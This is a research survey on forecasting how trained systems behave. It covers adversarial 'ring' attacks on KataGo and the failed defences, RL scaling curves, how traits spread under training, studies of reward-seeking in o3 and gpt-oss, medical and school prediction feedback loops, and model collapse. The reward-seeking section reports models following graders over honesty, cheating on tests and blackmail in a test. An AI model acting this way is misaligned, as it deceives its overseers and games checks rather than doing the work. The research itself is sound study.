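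The first adversary got KataGo to end the game early by passing. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute, it won 99.9% of games against a version that did no search. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then enclosed the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. The new adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million.

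The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. The results are therefore non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary's rating would be about 600 points above KataGo's if it were based on their games against each other, but below the amateurs' if it were based on its games against them. Wang and colleagues' result shows that non-transitivity can persist at superhuman strength, although some theorists had expected it to fade as players of games like Go became more skilled.

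Other strong Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The same adversary won some games against them without further training, and human experts learned to carry out the attack by hand and consistently beat several of the programs.

### Three defences

Because the attack is simple to describe, KataGo's developer and other researchers tried to use training to defend against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each defended program.

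KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions containing the ring. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. During KataGo's turns, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

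Training against the known attack worked well against that attack. The nine-round program beat every earlier adversary and typically needed little search to do so. The fresh adversaries did much better:

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
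| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

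The transformer's figure looks high because the transformer's training was short and the total includes training the older adversary from which the attack started. The extra training for the new attack took less compute than training the transformer.

Most of these adversaries varied the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. These changes make no real difference to a human defender, who can capture the inner group first. The adversary behind the 91% result instead induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing.

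The defences did make the program harder to attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo still worked at very high visit counts. A test at one search setting therefore doesn't predict the result at another. The nine rounds also weakened the program in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended program they started from won 66% of its games against the final defended one.

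Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least training compute an attacker needs to reach a given win rate while using no more search than the defender. Attack experiments can only put an upper limit on this number, because an undiscovered attack may need less compute. A defended program that survives all known attacks may therefore still lose to a new one.

### Why a good rating and a cheap defeat are compatible

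An Elo rating reflects average performance against a pool of opponents, which in self-play are the agent's own past and present versions. Suppose KataGo mishandles rings of stones, but a ring decides only one self-play game in 100,000. Fixing the flaw would raise KataGo's self-play win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of an Elo point. Even a million games would measure the win rate only to within about 0.05 points, which is too imprecise to reveal the flaw. Self-play would also provide almost no training signal for correcting it. Yet an adversary that can create a ring in nearly every game would beat KataGo almost every time.

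The old average stops applying because the mix of situations has changed, as it did for the agent that learned to take the risky action B more often. But here an attacker chooses the new mix after seeing the program. In terms of performative prediction, the distribution of opponents depends on which program the developer releases. The nine-round defence was a form of repeated retraining, and it had not converged. Each new version learned to beat the previous adversary, but the last adversary could still beat every version, including the newest. A forecast such as "this program beats the known attack 95% of the time" was accurate for that attack but was little help in predicting results against the opponent that the program's release would provoke.

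The conditions of play also affect results, even when nobody is exploiting a known flaw. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 valued the handicap at about 17 points of territory (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. After losing the first game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without heavy fighting (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026).

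Ratings from even games don't forecast handicap games, so the match didn't contradict KataGo's rating. Three games are also too few to estimate much. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 30%, he would have had a 22% chance of winning at least two of the three. Neither report describes an attempt to use the ring, so the match provides no evidence about whether the latest KataGo has overcome it.

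### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw. Go programs from different developers share it, so the cause is probably something the programs have in common. One candidate was the convolutional network, which might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. But a transformer-based program was also defeated, which counts against that explanation and leaves self-play as the next obvious candidate. An agent that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails in others.

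The architecture may still contribute to the vulnerability. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional layers with transformer layers and substantially reduced the ring attack's average success rate from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of ring positions from the original attack. However, those positions are a fixed test, and the defended versions of KataGo also did well on fixed tests before new adversaries beat them.

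KataGo's developer offers a fuller explanation in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the three defences. Rings rarely occur in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them. They also vary enormously in size, in the safety of the group inside and in the space around each group, and an adversary needs to find only one variety that the network misjudges. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play supplies plenty of them, and what the network learns from these fights doesn't seem to carry over to rings.

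Neumann and Gros's study of Zipf's law provides indirect support. In Connect Four, their agents judged rare positions less accurately than common ones, even though the rare positions were easier for a conventional solver to solve. If the same is true in Go, an agent could master complicated fights that are common and still misjudge a simple one that is rare.

The developer explains the two-stone trick similarly. The rule against repetition makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape the adversary uses is usually harmless. The network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the rule.

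Self-play can explain why the dangerous positions were missing from the training data. It explains less well why adding them helped so little against close variants, when a human who understands one ring can defend against the others. Both defences that added rings remained vulnerable to such variants, even the one that devoted 18% of KataGo's games to rings. Poor generalisation by the network is therefore probably also part of the cause. The two explanations are hard to separate because each adversary tends to repeat one variety of ring, and nine rounds may have provided too few varieties. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, since it took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

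A direct test would be to train the same network with a different method and attack it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that maintain a population of varied strategies or aim directly at an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Idealised forms of self-play also provably converge to an equilibrium, so a proof about an idealised version of another method would not be enough, and the trained program would still need to be attacked. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an attacker searches for a flaw. All the adversaries in the table trained against frozen programs, so their win rates don't show how they would fare against an opponent that updates between games.

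## Extrapolating reinforcement learning in language models

Developers often train language models on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding exercises. The program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The average score is easier to forecast than a self-play rating, because the developer picks the problems and the grading program in advance and no opponent is looking for a flaw, but it is harder to forecast how the model will get that score.

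### What the model generates and what stays fixed

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) trains models on about 53,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 answers to the same problem. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

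The model generates the answers, so they change whenever it does. The problems and the marking don't depend on the model, so scores from different points in training are comparable, as are scores on the fixed tests that gave smooth curves for models that write their own problems. But a forecaster can't assume the answers will stay the same. A trick that appears in one answer in a thousand today may appear in half of them after more training.

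The problems that the model learns from also change as it improves, even though the problem set stays the same. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gives a mix of right and wrong answers in 56% of groups of 16, while one that solves it 99% of the time does so in only 15%. As the model improves, easy problems therefore drop out of the training signal and harder ones enter it.

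### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later used for self-written problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R is the pass rate, the share of correct answers. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). As before, R₀ is the starting value, A the ceiling and B the steepness. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain.

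Suppose R₀ is 0.25, A is 0.61, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate reaches 0.43 at 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.577 at 50,000 and 0.593 at 100,000, so the last 50,000 GPU-hours add less than two percentage points.

In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model up to 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the extrapolated curve. The same happened with a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, when they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out at random from the original set, so the test problems were of the same kind as those used in training.

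These forecasts were checked against outcomes, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted to a finished run. However, they extrapolated to only 2 and 2.8 times the fitted compute, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested ratings for game-playing agents at ten and a hundred times. Near the ceiling, a forecast of no change can also do well. In the example above, it would miss by only 1.6 points.

The curve is more useful for choosing between training recipes, because a method that performs best with little compute can fall behind with more. Khatri and colleagues compared variants of their recipe by fitting the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 16,000.

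### One ceiling per recipe

The ceiling depends on implementation details unrelated to the difficulty of the problems. To save time, Khatri and colleagues generated answers on some processors while updating the model on others. The answers therefore came from a slightly older version of the model, and the training program corrected for this with a likelihood ratio, as in the methods for reweighting an agent's log. But the two groups of processors ran different software, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same text, so the ratios were slightly wrong.

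Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision during both generation and training raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who had fitted the curve before this fix would have forecast that no amount of compute could take the model past 0.52. The loss function and batch size also changed the ceiling. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached it.

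Some recipes became unstable when Khatri and colleagues ran them beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. For the stable recipes, the extrapolated curves matched later results. The formula can only rise towards its ceiling, so it cannot represent a collapse. It forecasts the score of a run that stays stable, and a developer with a new recipe would need to estimate separately how likely the run is to stay stable.

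### Runs too short to show their ceiling

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that a short run can't identify the ceiling. To see why, compare the curve above with one that has a ceiling of 0.80, a C_mid of about 11,100 GPU-hours and a B of 0.87:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling 0.61 | Pass rate, ceiling 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
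| 2,000 | 0.353 | 0.351 |
| 4,000 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 50,000 | 0.577 | 0.683 |
| 100,000 | 0.593 | 0.729 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points up to 4,000 GPU-hours, but by almost 14 points at 100,000. An evaluation with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems has a sampling error of up to 0.4 points, so the early scores would hardly distinguish the two curves.

Shen and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. They treat this as a local approximation, since the line would eventually pass 100%. In the table, a line through the scores at 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours gives 0.64 at 100,000, which is above one curve's ceiling and well below the other curve.

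They also tried to forecast the results of reinforcement learning before it began. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the models on puzzles, rewarding only complete, correct solutions. A model's error at predicting human moves predicted well how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The slope of the line also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data.

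This kind of forecast helps a developer decide how to divide a budget between the two stages. The evidence outside chess is thinner. Shen and colleagues tested one language model with a billion parameters at several points in its pretraining on mathematical text, and found that longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both the S-shaped curve and the straight line as approximations from a model of how training selects between reasoning strategies. They also used fitted curves to predict scores later in training, and the reliability of these predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. When they trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other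 got worse. A curve fitted to scores on held-out mathematics problems is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how a model will do at planning or coding.

### A higher score from fewer methods

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods a Qwen model used to answer 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used a single method, based on binary search, all 16 times.

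About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods were not necessarily new, since a method that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

Concentrating on fewer methods can raise a model's average score while reducing the range of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. With 1,024 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve all ten. If training raises its success rate to 60% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, its average on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%, but it can never solve more than five. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern most often in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems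 solved rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

### How a trait spreads

A trait here is anything a developer can measure in an answer, such as its length, its tone or whether it cheats. In a simple model of training, the probability π(y) of an answer y with reward r(y) changes at the rate

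η · π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where η is the speed of learning. Biologists call this a replicator equation. Answers with above-average rewards become more common, and the ones that are already common gain the most. If z(y) measures the trait, multiplying by z(y) and adding up over all possible answers gives

rate of change of the average trait = η · Cov(z, r).

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. It is the selection term in the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning and uses it to explain how a trait can spread even if the grader ignores it.

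Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are boastful, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the rest receive 0.5, because the model happens to boast when it uses a better method. The covariance between boasting and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, so with η = 0.1, boasting becomes more common by 0.16 percentage points per step. Once the model uses the better method everywhere, boasting no longer predicts a higher reward and stops spreading, but nothing in the equation makes it decline.

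Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. But a covariance measured on a model's current answers predicts only the next small change, because the answers then shift and change the covariance.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a longer forecast using a behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of how often the behaviour occurs divided by how often it doesn't. If answers with the behaviour receive higher rewards than the alternatives by a constant number of standard deviations, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. The same reasoning implies that the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same prompt, and stops rising when those rewards are all equal.

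After fitting one constant to a single run, Beam's developers predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation with the actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions explained about 62% of the variation. With that constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning, they also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This is the most direct evidence in this area that a developer can forecast what kind of behaviour training will produce, as well as the score.

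Such a forecast requires the behaviour's starting frequency, which may be too low to measure. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in 100,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000. If training then multiplied its odds by 22,000 (an increase of 10 in the log-odds), the behaviour would appear in 18% of answers.

The starting frequency also depends on earlier training that developers don't fully understand. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) attributes many of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Engels and Nanda traced two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the examples. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed the traits, but deleting those prompts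 did not.

The simple replicator equation also leaves out how learning on one problem affects answers to another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how models collapse onto a few strategies, includes this effect by making each answer's growth depend on the rewards of other answers, weighted by how strongly an update on one changes the probability of the other. It also adds random terms for the choice of problems and answers in each batch. To make exact forecasts, a developer would need to know the weights between answers, which change during training.

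### Two strategies with the same reward curve

Suppose a model starts by using one strategy in 99% of its answers and earns an average reward of 0.4 with it. In the other 1%, it uses a second strategy that earns 0.9. With η at 0.1, the replicator equation gives:

| Training steps | Share of answers using the second strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.70 |
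| 150 | 95% | 0.87 |

The reward follows a smooth S-shaped curve. The table would be identical whether the second strategy was a better method of proof or a way of fooling the grader, so a smooth reward curve gives almost no information about which strategy earns the reward.

The slope of the curve shows how much the rewards vary. In the simple model, if the trait is the reward itself, the average reward rises at η times the variance of the rewards, so a steep curve means that some answers score much better than others. Finding out what those answers have in common requires reading them.

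The level of the curve can occasionally show that a model is earning some of its reward by invalid methods. For example, a score of 87% shows this if the developer knows, independently of the curve, that valid methods can solve at most 70% of the problems.

If the second strategy is visible in the answers, the developer can count the answers that use it and forecast its share directly. The log-odds are the right quantity to extrapolate. A straight line through the log-odds at steps 0 and 50 gives the correct share at step 150, 95%, while one through the shares themselves gives 31%.

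Rewards can't separate two strategies that produce the same answers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains what a model learns by how far a pattern of thinking leads to behaviour that training reinforces and how probable the pattern was beforehand. A motive to be helpful and a motive to get a high score lead to the same answer whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The relative frequency of the two motives then depends on what the model was like before and on how they affect its behaviour elsewhere in training.

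### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate these motives. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two. Both copies then face the same task, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the documents.

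Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a model might not believe it or might recognise that it is being tested. One model in the study reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. With about 300 trials per figure, that growth is too large to be due to chance.

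The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the model already behaved as if the grader rewarded finishing. Both sets of documents substantially lowered the early version's rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any document about honesty makes a model somewhat more honest. Comparing the two copies largely cancels this effect.

They found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned style, such as the type of quotation mark. On average, later versions followed the grader over users or developers more often, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the results changed little over the run, which suggests that training increased attention to the grader specifically. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, also became more sensitive to the grader after other researchers trained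 it to cheat on tests. Its average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed in length or variety, or o3 may be unusual. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase reward-seeking, but two model families are too few to say how often it does.

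### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced the Trait Selection Decomposition framework to make these arguments easier to compare and test. The framework expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as quantities that developers can measure.

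A small calculation shows why variety among training environments could matter. Suppose each environment (a set of tasks with its own grader) has a trick that works only there, and each trick starts out 1,000 times as common in its own environment as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The trick and the general strategy earn equal rewards. Assume also that a strategy rewarded throughout training has its odds multiplied by 22,000 in total, and that whatever the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over completely to the others.

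| Environments | Growth of each special trick | Growth of the general strategy | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000-fold | 22,000-fold | Trick, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 150-fold | 22,000-fold | Trick, by about 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 12-fold | 22,000-fold | General strategy, by about 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold | General strategy, by about 8 to 1 |

With more environments, each trick gets a smaller share of the training, but all of the training reinforces the general strategy. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training can lead to reward-seeking even when its initial probability is much lower. The boundary between training that ends in reward-seeking and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial probability and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

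In real training, however, learning carries over only partly, and growth slows once the model succeeds. A general strategy also doesn't have to be reward-seeking. Understanding what users want would work across environments too, wherever graders reward it. Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more tasks would remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses each grader's preferences will score well on every task.

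Apollo Research has changed its priorities for a related reason. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks tests of current models below research on how training shapes future ones, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Forecasting reward-seeking would require repeating the experiment with invented documents at several points in a training run and extrapolating the gap between the two copies. The o3 honesty test compared only two points, which can show a rise but not the shape of the curve.

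## Field studies and experiments on continually updated systems

Schools and hospitals have used predictive models for years, but their records provide only limited evidence of how a model's influence affects its forecasts. An outcome such as graduation comes years after the prediction, people act on the prediction in the meantime, and nobody observes what would have happened without the prediction.

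### A school warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Every year the system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to help high-risk students first.

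Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students. Roughly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The labels sorted students well, but these rates can't establish whether a high-risk label helped anyone, because the students who received it were already more likely to drop out.

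The researchers estimated the label's effect by comparing students just above and just below the cutoff. The system added about 3 percentage points to each student's score and labeled students high risk if their adjusted score was below 78.5%. Students with adjusted scores of 78.4% and 78.6% are nearly identical and live through the same changes in schools and the economy, but only the first gets the high-risk label. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is therefore an estimate of the label's effect. A similar comparison works for the line between low and moderate risk.

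| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But both intervals include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the study would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo later cited the study as showing a discontinuous jump at the cutoff, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

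The estimate also covers only the label's effect on students near the cutoff. It leaves out any effect the system had on schools as a whole. Nobody systematically recorded what schools did for the students they were warned about, so even a clear effect would have been hard to explain.

Students with higher forecast scores graduated more often, but the system's scores consistently understated the chance of graduating. Among White students with a graduation rate of 80%, the typical score was around 35%. Successful help would make the scores too low, but this 45-point gap is more than nine times the estimated effect at the cutoff. Help might have had a larger effect on students far below the cutoff, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

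Any such effect could reach the retrained models only slowly. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. At that pace, the system could complete only two or three rounds of feedback in a decade.

Randomised trials provide a comparison group. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial of warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in schools with a warning system, while suspensions and the share of students with low grades had not changed. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* reports that in a larger trial in Guatemala, assigning a school to the programme cut dropout between primary and lower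 secondary school by 1.3 percentage points, or 4%. Among schools that complied, the reduction was 3 percentage points. The programme combined predictions with support for students, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the predictions.

### Clinical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Medical records contain the effects of treatment, so a model trained on them can learn a dangerous rule before anyone uses the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

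A test on held-out patients would have confirmed the rule, because those asthmatics had also received intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide to send asthmatics home would have removed the treatment that made the forecast true. The researchers saw the danger only because one of their methods produced readable rules. They assumed that their most accurate model, a neural network, had learned the same pattern, and they never used it on patients. Because they prevented the self-induced shift, this case provides no measurement of the harm.

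In the asthma case, deployment would at least have made the forecasts visibly wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also harm patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or improves. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

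Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, with these survival rates:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 70% (treated) | 70% (treated) |
| Fast tumours | 50% (treated) | 30% (untreated) |
| All patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

AUC, the usual measure of a clinical model's accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises here because the two groups now differ more. One patient in ten died because of the model, but a hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

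A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it has no effect on outcomes. Such a model either leaves each group's treatment unchanged or changes it where treatment makes no difference. A model that saved lives would also lose calibration, so a loss of calibration does not prove harm.

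Retraining, the usual response to lost calibration, would make matters worse in this example. A model refitted to the new data predicts 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and 30% of these patients survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, and the harmful policy has become permanent.

A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is helping. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to its predictions with fluids and steroids, which keep the patients' blood pressure up, so the model appears to overestimate the risk.

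van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Their theorems assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model uses one new yes-or-no feature. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful models sometimes raised AUC by more than 0.1. This establishes that the problem doesn't need extreme conditions, but how many hospital models have it remains unknown.

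### Separating the model's effect from outside change

A hospital that compares survival before and after introducing a model can't tell whether the model caused the difference, because staff, drugs and patients change as well. In Lee and Zrnic's formula, the observed data are a blend of the model's effect and outside change. Many combinations of the two would produce the same data, so more data of the same kind would measure the blend more precisely without separating its parts.

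To separate the effects of predictions from those of outside changes, an investigator needs cases that went through the same outside changes but received different predictions. The investigator can find such cases around an existing cutoff or create them by running a trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen groups of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

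*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a continuous stream of cases. Its detector replaces the deployed model's predictions with a fixed pattern, predicting 1 for one range of inputs and 0 for another and swapping the two every 1,000 cases. If predictions attract or repel cases of a certain kind, the number of those cases should rise and fall with the swaps, whereas outside change would not be expected to follow that schedule. The detector compares the first and last 100 cases of each 1,000-case period and runs one statistical test after 100,000 cases.

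In simulations where predictions repelled similar cases, the test detected the two strongest effects in at least 94% of runs, a moderate one in half and the weakest in 4%. It also reported an effect in 10% of runs that had none. Across all the experiments, that false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, although the test's significance level was 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider these rates low, but a user who took 1% as the false-alarm rate could badly underestimate it.

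ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the inputs, detected most of the simulated feedback caused by the deployed model, but it responds to outside change in the same way. DDM, another ordinary detector, monitors the error rate and detected none of the feedback, because the feedback made the cases easier to predict. Even the new detector works poorly once the deployed model has settled into a stable state, because the data then stop changing.

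The method requires some predictions to be deliberately wrong. A shop could accept that for an advertisement, but Wisconsin would have had to tell schools that some students at risk were safe. The detector also failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known feedback, so they added simulated feedback to existing records. Nobody knows whether the effects in a real system would be stronger or weaker.

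### Models retrained on their own output

Language and image models affect their own training data more directly, because developers collect that data from a web that increasingly contains model output. The decline that can follow is called "model collapse", and it can occur even in a model as simple as a bell curve.

Draw 100 values from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 fresh values from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n values. After t generations,

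expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance.

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The median run keeps only about 13%, because chance moves the variance up or down by a percentage each generation, and equal percentage rises and falls compound to a loss. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%. The average is higher than the median because a few runs keep much more of their variance.

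Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the expected decline in variance, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36% of its original value. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this corrected estimate and a fixed sample size, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the fitted mean drifts. Larger samples slow this process. With 10,000 values per generation, the expected variance under the maximum-likelihood estimate is still 99% of the original after 100 generations.

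#### The language-model experiment

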